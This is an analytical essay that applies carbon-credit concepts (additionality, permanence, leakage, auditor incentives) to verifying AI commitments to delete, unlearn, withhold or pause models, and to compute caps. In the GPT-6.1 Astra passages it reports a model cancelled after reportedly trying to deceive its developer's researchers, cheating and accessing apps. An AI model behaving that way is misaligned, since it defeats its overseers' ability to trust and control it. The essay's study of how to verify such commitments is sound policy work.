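# Permanence and additionality in verifying withheld AI capabilities

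## Carbon credits and the four AI commitments compared with them

Permanence and additionality are two standards for judging a claim to have prevented something. They come from carbon markets, in which companies and governments pay others to keep greenhouse gases out of the air. A payment has additionality if less gas reaches the air than would have without it. Permanence is how long that effect lasts before something undoes it.

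AI developers and governments now make or propose commitments whose product, like that of many carbon credits, is an absence. A developer may promise to delete a model, remove some dangerous knowledge from a model, or keep an ability from users, and a developer or a state may promise to pause development altogether. The verifier, who may be a regulator, an auditor, an inspector or a rival state, has to ask what would have happened without the commitment and how soon the missing thing could come back. Carbon buyers have faced the same questions since the first voluntary offset in 1989, and economists and ecologists have now reviewed enough of those purchases to know how often the answers were wrong.

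### What a carbon credit is

A carbon credit is a certificate for one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the air or kept from entering it. Projects may plant trees, capture gas from landfills, build wind farms, or pay landowners to leave a forest standing. A buyer who counts the credit against a ton of its own emissions is using it as an offset. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025), a review of the research literature, gives a hypothetical example in which a treaty requires Germany to cut its emissions by 100 million tons. Germany could pay for a renewable energy plant in Cambodia that avoids 10 million tons, and then cut only 90 million at home. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a cut has the same effect on the climate wherever it happens, and Germany saves money by paying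 for the cheaper one.

Two United Nations programs under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, the Clean Development Mechanism and Joint Implementation, issued 3.3 billion of the roughly 5.2 billion credits to date. Four independent registries issued the rest, and Verra runs the largest. Buyers include governments and companies with a legal cap on their emissions, and companies that have set voluntary targets such as "net zero".

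To get credits, a project's developer estimates how much gas would have reached the air without the project, which is called the baseline, and how much will reach it with the project. An outside auditor checks the estimate and later confirms that the project is running, and the registry issues credits for the difference. Nobody can measure the baseline, because it is hypothetical, so registries use proxies. *The Additionality Double Standard* (Salzman and Weisbach, 2024) describes one set of them: a project can qualify with the American Carbon Registry if it goes beyond both legal requirements and common practice in its industry and region, and faces a financial, technological or institutional barrier.

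### A forest that nobody meant to cut

Suppose a forest owner sells 100 credits for not felling trees that would release 100 tons of carbon dioxide if felled. The land is steep, no road reaches it, and the owner never intended to log it, so the payment prevents no emissions. The buyer uses the credits to emit 100 tons that it would otherwise have had to cut to meet its cap or promise, and the atmosphere ends up with 100 tons more than if the sale had never taken place.

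A more sincere owner might really have felled some of the trees, say those holding 40 of the 100 tons, so the additional effect is 40 tons. A sawmill that wanted the timber instead buys part of it from a neighbor, whose logging releases 10 tons. This is leakage, in which someone else supplies what the seller withheld and cancels part of the effect, here leaving 30 tons. Twelve years later, a fire burns half the forest, including half of the trees the payment had saved, and removes another 20 tons of the benefit. The fire is a reversal, an event that undoes an effect for which somebody has already received credit. Only 10 tons of benefit remain for the 100 credits issued. Issuing more credits than the real reduction justifies is over-crediting, and here it is tenfold, even though the owner counted the trees correctly.

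Real sales have come close to the first version. Salzman and Weisbach recount that The Nature Conservancy, the world's largest land trust, sold credits certified by the American Carbon Registry for sparing a forest that turned out to be a bird refuge, probably the last place loggers would have threatened.

### How much of the credited reduction was real

The tenfold figure is plausible. Romm and colleagues found that the most widely used programs overestimate their effect on the climate "often by a factor of five to ten or more", and that the problem has persisted through two decades of attempts to fix it. Their evidence includes a meta-analysis from the year before, so the two works are not independent confirmations.

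*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 14 studies covering 2,346 projects. Each study compared its projects with a control group, the projects' own past, or values from the scientific literature. The projects accounted for almost a billion credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. Less than 16% of the projects' credits corresponded to real emission reductions, and the share varied widely by project type.

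| Type of project | What the developer does | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | Captures and destroys a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | Protects forest against clearing | 25% |
| SF6 destruction | Captures and destroys another industrial waste gas | 16% |
| Cookstoves | Gives households stoves that burn less fuel | 11% |
| Wind power (China) | Builds wind farms that feed the grid | No significant effect |
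| Improved forest management (US) | Fells less timber, or fells it later | No significant effect |

The overall figure may understate real emission reductions, because Probst and colleagues entered a zero wherever the underlying studies found no statistically significant effect, and a study can miss an effect that exists. It may also overstate them, because most of the studies checked only some of the ways a project can earn too many credits, and the calculation leaves out later fires. The figure also does not cover the whole market. No study of landfill gas projects, which Romm and colleagues count among the better kinds, met the criteria.

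The American forests earned credits without deceit by anyone in particular. The rules often set a project's baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in that region. Owners who had logged lightly for decades already had more carbon per hectare than the average, so they could join, change nothing, and collect credits for the difference. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the people who need to do the least to qualify for it.

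Wind power shows most clearly how a baseline can go wrong, because outsiders can look up the few things that a wind farm's prospects depend on. The Clean Development Mechanism counted a farm as additional if its rate of return cleared a benchmark only with income from credits. Applicants supplied the figures, and officials often had no way to verify them. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) instead used weather and grid data to judge the sites of 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for credits. They then looked for credited farms that were bigger, windier and closer to a grid connection than some farm built in the same state and year without credits.

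The two wind farms in one such pair are ten miles apart in Gujarat. The credited farm at Jangi had a capacity of 91.8 megawatts. The uncredited farm at Surajbari had a capacity of only 7.5 megawatts, had weaker wind, and was three miles farther from the nearest substation. If the worse project was worth building without credits, the better one surely was too. Calel and colleagues found 257 such credited farms, which held 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power. That share is a minimum, because a farm without a worse, uncredited neighbor may also have needed no help. A lottery would have given fewer credits to the obviously profitable farms than the official screening did.

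Calel and colleagues calculated that the other credited farms could have made up for the waste by encouraging wind power in general only if they had prompted half of all the wind capacity that India built outside the program.

For forests, researchers have to construct the baseline. They combine unprotected areas with a history similar to the project's into a "synthetic control", and use deforestation there to estimate what would have happened on the project's land without the project. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to 26 sites in six countries and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Verra, the registry that had certified such projects, published a rebuttal, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)*, which objected to the sample, among other things, because the registry then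 listed 93 such projects. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a larger sample of 52 projects in 12 countries. Only 13.2% of the credits matched forest that the projects had actually preserved, according to Eos' *REDD+ Results and Realities*.

The result for any single project is much less reliable than the average. Probst and colleagues compared two research teams' estimates for the same 26 forest projects. One team estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other 18.5%, and their estimates for individual projects correlated only moderately, at 0.4. An evaluator who rejects the seller's baseline therefore has to replace it with another estimate, which can also be wrong. Over-crediting also does not necessarily mean that a project failed, as Julia Jones, a co-author of another evaluation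 of tropical forest projects, insists in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*. Many of the projects did slow deforestation, but they sold about ten times as many credits as they had earned.

### California's hundred-year reserve

An effect can be real when it is sold and disappear later. California lets polluters under its emissions cap cover a limited part of their obligation with offsets, most of which come from forests across the United States. State law requires the reductions to be permanent, which the California Air Resources Board has interpreted as lasting at least 100 years. No landowner can guarantee that a forest will go a century without burning, so each project puts a share of its credits into a common reserve, the buffer pool. When trees burn, the board cancels one reserve credit for every ton lost. Each project contributes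 between 2 and 4% of its credits to cover fire.

Badgley and colleagues (2022), in *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, tested whether the program had set aside enough credits to cover fire losses. They laid maps of past fires over the project boundaries, found six projects that had burned, and calculated the losses from official reports where these existed and from satellite estimates of tree death where they did not. In less than ten years, fires had destroyed between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits' worth of carbon, or 95 to 114% of what the program had set aside for a hundred years of fire. They could find no analysis to justify the contribution rates, which made no allowance for a warming climate and used the same scale for a forest in upstate New York as for one in the arid West.

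The reserve did not run out, because any credit in it can cover any kind of loss. Badgley and Cullenward (2022) made that point themselves in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, where they also compared the first official loss reports with the satellite estimates. The estimate was slightly too high for one project. At the much larger Colville project in Washington State, the official loss was 3.18 million tons, against an estimate of at most 2.39 million, perhaps because storms had also felled trees there.

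Badgley (2025) estimated in *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* that fire had consumed almost 40% of the whole reserve by September 2025, although only 20% was meant for fire. The official balance looked better because the public accounts still omitted one Oregon project's losses five years after a fire there, even though the rules allow only 23 months for a report. In July 2026 two more credited forests were burning, and Badgley (2026), in *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects*, expected one of them alone to remove over 500,000 credits from the reserve, about 2% of what remained. The regulator must report to the state legislature on the offset program by December 31, 2026, according to Mason (2026) in *Offset Updates for Climate Center webinar*.

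California considered permanence more carefully than most sellers of carbon credits, whose contracts commonly run for 20 to 40 years. Its mistake was to charge a fixed premium for a growing risk. Crediting an AI commitment for a term of years raises the same problem if the commitment becomes easier to undo during that term.

### Why nobody in the market objected

Every carbon credit counts as one ton whatever its quality, so a buyer does not suffer from a bad credit the way a builder suffers from bad steel. Buyers therefore have a reason to look for the cheapest credits, which tend to come from sellers who can charge very little because they had to change nothing. A generous baseline gives the seller more credits to sell and the buyer a lower price, while everyone else bears the loss. Romm and colleagues cite an analysis of the 20 companies that used the most offsets from the largest registries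 between 2020 and 2023, which found that 87% of those offsets came from project types with a high risk of over-crediting.

Developers of carbon-credit projects choose and pay the auditors who check their work, at every stage from planning to monitoring, as Mongabay reported in *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection Agency, told Mongabay that a negative verdict can be "potentially fatal" for the auditor who gives it. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that no auditor in this position can vouch for a project. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they attribute this to economic incentives and unconscious bias, so the problem extends to honest auditors.

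Earlier research found that 95 Verra projects had overstated their benefits. Of the Verra-approved auditors still active at the end of 2024, 64% had validated at least one of these projects, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025). Because the sample includes only projects with known overstatements, the percentage doesn't measure how often auditors err, but it does make it hard to blame the problem on a few rogue firms.

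The Joint Implementation program comes closer to a test of the incentive, because its host countries chose and paid the auditors. In a random sample that Romm and colleagues describe, 77% of the projects approved by the biggest auditing firm rested on implausible claims of additionality. Among projects approved by other firms, 12% rested on implausible claims and another 46% on questionable ones. Auditors evidently can be stricter, but the lax firm had audited the projects behind 78% of the program's credits, and its market share grew over time. Registries have little reason to intervene, since they also compete for business and earn a fee on each credit they issue. The usual fixes, such as discounts and larger reserves, leave these incentives in place.

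### Whether offsets face too strict a standard

Salzman and Weisbach accept that a large fraction of offsets may not be additional, but they object that critics hold offsets to a test that almost no other public program has to pass. Whenever a government subsidizes an activity, some of the money goes to people who would have done the same thing without it. An American tax credit for low-income housing has helped to finance about three million homes. Builders would have put up some of them anyway, but nobody asks a builder to prove that the credit was necessary. Medicare insures many people over 65 who would have bought insurance themselves. Governments either ignore the waste or use a rough filter, such as a limit on tenants' income. Salzman and Weisbach argue that few people recognize this waste as non-additionality because tax lawyers call it "buying the base" and aid economists call it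 poor targeting. They attribute the harsher treatment of offsets to framing, since the buyer looks like a polluter who has broken a promise and visibly misses a numerical target.

Calel and colleagues distinguish a wasted subsidy, which only costs money, from a wasted offset, which also permits someone to emit more. They estimate that needless credits for Indian wind farms raised global emissions by 28 million tonnes, if buyers used them all. Salzman and Weisbach reply to objections of this type that a housing program with a fixed number of tax credits also falls short of its goal when builders waste them. That is true, but the housing program can still leave people better off than no program would, while the wasted offset leaves the climate worse off. The stricter standard seems right wherever someone uses the credit as a permission, and Salzman and Weisbach's tolerance of waste seems right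 elsewhere.

AI commitments fall on both sides of that line. If a developer gets some good publicity for deleting a model it was going to retire anyway, not much harm follows. But if a regulator waives a safety test because of that deletion, or a rival state halts its own program in return for a pause that would have happened anyway, the result can be more dangerous than if nobody had committed to anything.

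### Weights, fine-tuning, compute and the four commitments

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. They are stored in a large computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines. Producing the weights of a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute, the chips and computing operations used to train or run models. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data, takes very little by comparison. This difference matters a lot for permanence, because a developer that still has the weights may be able to restore a missing ability in an afternoon, while a burned forest needs decades to grow back.

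AI commitments also have no standard unit like the ton of carbon dioxide. A carbon auditor can at least count trees and convert the count into tons, which every buyer accepts. There is no agreed measure of how much danger is removed when a company deletes a model, so the parties have to decide what to count before they can argue about the baseline.

Deletion, the simplest of the four commitments to state, requires the developer to destroy every copy of a model's weights. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum settled a case with the US Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. One hidden copy makes a deletion ineffective from the first day, and training a new model on similar data reverses it later.

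In machine unlearning, the developer keeps the model but changes it so that chosen data or abilities no longer influence it. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft fine-tuned Llama 2, whose weights Meta had made available for download, until it seemed no longer to know the Harry Potter books. A model that has stopped giving answers may still hold the knowledge in its weights. If it does, a little more fine-tuning can undo the unlearning, as a forest fire can release the carbon stored under a credit.

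Capability withholding means not giving users access to an AI capability that a developer has or could build. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with the full version of GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce disinformation and spam. Two recent computer science graduates published their own replica that August (leakage, in carbon-credit terms), and OpenAI released the full model in November (a reversal).

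A pause temporarily stops one or more companies from developing some class of models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a few weeks later that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so promising to observe the pause might have changed little about what OpenAI trained in those months.

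## Writing a commitment as a claim that can be checked

A verifier could check very little in Altman's remark about GPT-5. OpenAI chose its models' names, so it could have trained a stronger model under another name without making the remark false. The phrase "for some time" set no end date. Altman also did not say how an outsider could check the claim, or what would follow if the company changed its plans.

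A verifier can expose gaps like these before any inspection starts by rewriting the statement as a claim with six parts. The object is what will be absent, which may be a set of weights, a capability or an activity such as training. The scope is how far the object extends, such as to copies, derived models or successors. The baseline is what would have happened without the commitment. The duration needs a start and either an end date or a condition that ends it. The remaining parts are the evidence the verifier will see and the consequence of a breach.

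### A deletion clause, part by part

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a deletion commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its safety conditions for training and releasing models. In version 2.2, Anthropic considered the case of a model that needed stronger protection than the company could yet provide. If temporary measures could not make the weights secure enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights."

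The object is clear, but the scope is missing, since the clause did not mention backups, fine-tuned versions or copies on a cloud provider's machines. For the baseline, Anthropic would first have tried milder measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and it predicted in the policy that anything stronger "should rarely be necessary". The duration was better specified, because a neighboring clause barred the company from training any model of equal or greater capability until the required security was in place. Anthropic therefore could not have deleted a model and trained a replacement the next week. The clause offered outsiders no evidence of deletion. A company officer had to tell the board if Anthropic broke the policy in a way that posed a material risk.

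Version 3.0 dropped the deletion clause in 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced this and other changes through successive safety policies from seven developers. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where developers had published an account of the revision, 64% of substantive changes could not be fully identified from that account. Language models did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, a verifier should keep a dated copy of the text. Meta once replaced its policy without changing the version number, and the new file no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

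The verb in a commitment also affects whether it can be checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a clause in which xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are unjustifiable. xAI cannot break that clause, because "may" also allows it to do nothing. Eight of the twelve developers in that evaluation scored 25% or less on their policies for halting development when safeguards fall short.

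The consequences of breaking a commitment are often its weakest part. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House plan for independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the plan as part of a self-regulatory approach. A "morally binding" commitment doesn't specify what a signatory would lose by breaking it.

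The table fills in the six parts for an example of each commitment.

| Part | Deletion | Unlearning | Withholding | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights of one named model | Ability to help make a nerve agent, in one named model | Ability to break into computer networks unaided | Training runs above a stated amount of compute |
| Scope | Backups, partners' copies, fine-tuned and compressed versions | All versions in use, and copies saved before the unlearning | All customers and partners; later models with the same ability | All sites, subsidiaries and contractors |
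| Baseline | Developer would have kept the model in storage | Developer would have released it with the ability intact | Developer would have released it on a planned date | Developer would have started two such runs |
| Duration | Permanent for these copies; no equivalent model for three years | As long as anyone can use the model | Until a named safeguard passes an outside test | Twelve months, with stated terms for restarting |
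| Evidence | Storage inventory and proof that the drives were overwritten | Tests of answers, then attempts to restore the ability | Access logs and tests of the products on sale | Inventory of chips and records of their use |
| Consequence | Regulator restores the tests it had waived | Developer withdraws the model | Fine for each day of access | Other parties may resume training |

Whether a commitment covers a model or its capabilities can decide whether a later release counts as a breach. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The baseline is unusually clear because the company had been planning an October launch, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed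 apps*. But the reported problem was the model's conduct, which included trying to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI could therefore release a better-behaved model with the same skills without breaching its commitment, and anyone who had credited the company with withholding those skills would have to withdraw that credit.

A commitment to pause needs similarly careful wording, because developers use compute to serve customers and to do both capability and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes a pause in which all compute goes to customers from one in which the freed compute goes to safety research. If safety research continues, the verifier also has to check that it really is safety research.

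### How much a commitment changes

Once the claim has its six parts, its effect can be written as a sum over the months it lasts:

$$\text{Effect} = \sum_{t}\bigl[B(t) - A(t)\bigr] - L$$

B(t) is how available the capability would have been in month t without the commitment, and A(t) is how available it is with the commitment. Both range from 0, when nobody can use it, to 1, when it is as available as after an ordinary release. L is the part of the gap between B and A that other suppliers fill, summed over the same months. Additionality is the size of the gap, and permanence is how long it lasts.

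Suppose a developer announces that it will withhold a hacking tool for a year. The tool needed three more months of testing anyway, so B is 0 for three months and 1 for the next nine. At the start of month 11, someone steals the weights and posts them online, so A is 1 for the last two months. This leaves a gap of seven months, but a rival releases an equally good tool at the start of month 8, which fills months 8, 9 and 10. L is therefore 3 and the effect is 4 months, a third of the year announced. In practice, A and B will be rough guesses, but to use the formula the parties must at least state which guess they disagree about.

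Leakage (L) can be far more abrupt for a withheld AI capability than for a forest. When a sawmill turns to a neighbor for timber, the neighbor must fell more trees for every extra order, whereas a single model offered as a free download can supply everyone. Whether the other supplier would have released its model anyway makes no difference, because the user has the capability either way.

Anthropic's current policy on pausing reads almost like a condition on L. The old version required the company to stop training if its security fell short. Under the current version, as Zhu quotes it, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments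 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a fair point about leakage, but the policy leaves the company to judge when its own promise has lapsed.

Leakage from a pause may be delayed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas spreading from the leader. When the leader stops, that source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real country. If they were roughly right, a leader's three-month pause would lose little to leakage, but a two-year pause could lose a great deal.

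### Proving that something is missing

A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report on how states could check one another's compliance, that a state has no equally simple way to prove it lacks a capability. A government can show inspectors what a research team does all day, but it can hardly show them that no other team exists.

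Deletion is an extreme case because a single hidden copy would refute the claim, but no finite search can confirm it, since a copy could be somewhere the inspectors didn't look. A search that finds nothing still makes a hidden copy less likely. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden copy, and runs a search with a 50% chance of finding one if it exists. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden copy falls to about 5%. Searching the same places again would lower it very little.

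Harack and colleagues describe three methods that inspectors use. Inspectors ask for declarations, because a list of named sites and machines is easier to check than a general denial. They look for omissions and inconsistencies in those declarations, which also deters people from leaving things out. They also account for any input whose quantity is limited and known. If a country has 100,000 advanced chips and can show what 95,000 of them were doing, a secret project has at most 5,000 to work with.

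Counting works best for a pause, since training needs many chips, but even there it has limits. The country may have made some chips in secret. Harack and colleagues also deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. Under those assumptions, the 5,000 missing chips matter more each year. Inspectors have nothing comparable to count for deletion, because ordinary storage devices are everywhere and a set of weights fits on a few of them.

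### Openness and secrets

More access would make verification easier, but the inspected party has reasons to refuse it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective inspections would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. A military that relies on AI may be equally unwilling to reveal where its chips are.

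The conflict is worse when the information is more sensitive and when the verifier sees more of it than the claim requires. It is milder when foreign intelligence services already have the information, since a state loses nothing by showing inspectors what its rivals have photographed by satellite. The most useful remedy is therefore a check that reveals less. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose hardware inside data centers and a shared facility that both sides have inspected, where computers could test whether a rule was kept and reveal only the answer. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after about five years of serious effort.

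The evidence part of the claim should state whether the verifier will see the developer's list of storage sites. If a developer promises deletion but treats that list as a trade secret, nobody else can check the promise, and the verifier should find that out before giving anything in return.

### Where the comparison with carbon fails, and where it holds

A forest stays in one place, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them with almost no effort. The owner of a forest that loses half its trees to fire keeps half the benefit, whereas a developer that destroys nine of its ten copies of the weights has achieved very little if the tenth is usable.

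Reversal can also be deliberate and secret. Satellites can detect a forest fire, and past fires give some idea of how often to expect more. Restoring a deleted model from a backup isn't visible in the same way, and a developer is most likely to do it when the model has become most valuable. California's insurance reserve, which was based on past frequencies, was inadequate even for fire. A reserve calculated that way would be even less reliable for broken promises.

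Without a common unit, one failed commitment also can't be replaced with another. California can make up for any lost ton of carbon by cancelling any credit in its reserve. But there is no reserve of spare deletions to use when one fails, and an extra month of someone else's pause would not obviously compensate.

The last difference favors AI commitments. Unlike offsets, most of them don't give anyone permission to do harm, so an empty commitment is dangerous mainly when a regulator or rival becomes less cautious in return.

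The baseline and adverse selection problems with carbon offsets apply in full to withheld AI capabilities. *The Evolving Role of Greenhouse Gas Emission Offsets in Combating Climate Change* (Aldy and Halem, 2024) also lists double-counting among the standard worries about offsets. An AI company could double-count by holding back one model for six months and presenting the delay to a regulator as a withheld capability and to a rival as a pause.

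### Counting compute instead

Some proposals borrow a different part of climate policy, the emissions permit. Under cap-and-trade, a regulator limits total emissions and issues tradable permits that add up to the limit. The regulator only has to measure what companies emit, not estimate what they would have emitted without the program. Credit programs have no such limit, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) notes, so total emissions can keep rising while everyone earns credits.

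In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, the economist Joel Christoph argues that AI governance should adopt a cap like the one in carbon markets, but measured in compute, which cloud companies already log and bill by the hour. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and limit the total compute available for them. Developers would need permits for each run, and would need more permits per unit of compute if independent evaluators judged their safeguards weak. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system. *AI Cap-and-Trade* instead proposes capping the compute used to serve customers, because its main aim is efficiency and it argues that a cap that includes training would be too harsh on research.

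Christoph uses the European Union's carbon market as a precedent. It began in 2005 with too many permits, and the price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Even for this successful case, Christoph does not give a baseline for how much emissions would have fallen without the market.

Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work into pieces below the threshold, and that governments might use the monitoring to spy on private research. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise calls training compute easy to measure but "a very imperfect proxy" for risk, and advises against basing high-stakes decisions on it directly. The risk weighting would help with that, but it would remove the plan's main attraction, since somebody would again have to judge safety, and developers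 would have a financial stake in the judgment.

A cap would also change how much a voluntary pause achieves. A developer that stopped training could sell its unused permits to a competitor, which would train in its place. If the cap was tight enough that every permit would be used, L would cancel the whole effect of the pause unless the regulator withdrew the unused permits. And because Christoph's permits apply to training runs, they don't help with a promise to delete or withhold a model that already exists.

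## Testing whether the developer would have held back anyway

A pause is not additional if the developer had nothing ready to train, nor is withholding a model that was never going on sale. Carbon programs test for this, for example through the American Carbon Registry's checks on law, common practice and barriers. UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012), written for the Clean Development Mechanism, adds an investment analysis and a check on whether the project is the first of its kind. *How additional is the CDM?*, an assessment of the same program, also examines a rule on "prior consideration", meaning whether the applicant already had credits in mind when it decided to go ahead.

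For an AI commitment, these tests amount to four questions. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own files, which the developer can shape.

| Question | Documents that would settle it | How a developer could shape them |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law already require the act? | Statutes and their start dates; settlements with regulators | Announce a coming duty as a voluntary promise |
| Would holding back have paid anyway? | Chip allocations, training schedules, sales forecasts, test results, legal advice | Inflate the forecast sales; refuse to show the legal advice |
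| Is it common practice? | Other developers' policies and release histories; the developer's own | Describe the practice so narrowly that nobody else follows it |
| Did the decision come before the commitment? | Dated launch plans, board minutes, chip reservations, contracts with customers | Keep a dead launch plan on the books; decide orally and write the minutes later |

### Promises that have become duties

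The legal question is the easiest to answer because statutes are public and have dates. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), so a model can come under the law after its first release.

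The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). A large developer that promises today to publish a safety framework therefore adds nothing to what the law requires, although the same promise would have gone beyond the law in 2024.

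Laws in two more states take effect on January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a trade publication. A promise of three-day reporting is therefore additional for only a few more weeks, unless it covers incidents that the law leaves out. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day but doesn't require annual independent audits until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois enacted the law in July 2026, two months before six companies promised independent audits in the White House plan. From 2028, those promises will be additional only where they cover something the Illinois audits don't.

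California's section doesn't order anyone to pause, delete or withhold a model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law also left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits that earlier proposals included. All of these acts can therefore still pass the legal test in California.

A developer's legal duty to comply with its own framework creates a case between voluntary and required restraint. Suppose the framework contains a clause like Anthropic's old promise to delete weights that it could not secure. The developer chose to include the clause, but the law requires the developer to carry it out while it stays in the framework. Any credit should therefore go to adopting the clause, and later deleting the weights shouldn't earn more. The developer can still drop the clause if it publishes a reason.

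Passing the legal test proves very little. Salzman and Weisbach describe 9,700 acres in western Massachusetts owned by the Massachusetts Audubon Society, a conservation group. The society would almost certainly have protected the land anyway, but California certified credits for it because logging there was legal. Releasing a powerful AI model is usually legal too, so a developer's freedom to release one is similarly weak evidence that it would have done so.

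### When holding back pays for itself

Developers have ordinary reasons not to train or release a model. They may have too few chips, the product may not work well enough, or their lawyers may expect lawsuits. A verifier has to find out whether these reasons alone would have stopped the developer.

Carbon verifiers approach the equivalent question by examining the applicant's finances. Salzman and Weisbach describe how a verifier for the American Carbon Registry reviews an applicant's cash-flow analyses, checking whether the assumptions are defensible and how much the result would change if they did. The United Nations has kept this approach in the crediting program that succeeded the Clean Development Mechanism. Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* reports the adoption of a new investment analysis tool, which participants are to use to prove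 that credit revenue is vital to their projects.

Suppose a developer withholds a model that would have brought in $300 million in its first year. Serving the model would have taken chips that now earn $220 million a year running older products, and the company's lawyers expected $100 million in claims. Releasing it would have lost the company $20 million, so the company had a commercial reason to withhold it even without a commitment. If the lawyers had expected only $50 million in claims, a release would have made $30 million, and withholding the model would have meant giving up that profit. Whether the developer would have held back anyway therefore depends on a legal estimate that the verifier will probably never see.

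An AI developer has an incentive to make the release it gave up look profitable, whereas a wind farm owner seeking carbon credits wants the farm to look unprofitable without them. A verifier should therefore be most suspicious of high sales forecasts and low estimates of legal risk. A forecast that the developer gave its lenders before anyone discussed a commitment is better evidence than one prepared for the verifier, though it may be optimistic for other reasons.

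OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to count as additional, even though the company had planned to launch the model. A model that tried to deceive its own developer might also have been hard to sell to businesses, and OpenAI might have cancelled it for that reason alone.

The comparison that exposed India's needless wind credits could also test whether a developer would have held back anyway. If a developer with idle chips, a finished model and no commitment holds back, then a committed developer with fewer chips and a rougher model would probably have held back without its commitment. A verifier will rarely find such a pair because there are so few leading developers, but a pair would be much harder to fake than a forecast.

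### Common practice and earlier decisions

Verra lets some types of activity count as additional if adoption is no more than 5% of its potential. This threshold is useless for leading AI developers because, if there are a dozen of them, a single adopter already makes up 8%. It makes more sense to ask whether developers that made no commitment behave the same way, and how the developer being assessed behaved before it committed.

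Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. A promise at that point to test its next model for six months would have added little to what the company already did. California requires developers to report a model's release date but not the date when training ended, so its mandatory reports won't show how long a developer usually waits.

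A baseline taken from a company's own past can also distort what the company does next. Salzman and Weisbach mention an American tax credit that paid for 25% of research spending above a baseline specific to each company. Critics complained that it often discouraged research, which would make sense if spending more in one year raised the baseline for later years. An AI developer measured against its usual testing period would have a reason to rush one release and then claim credit for returning to its normal testing period.

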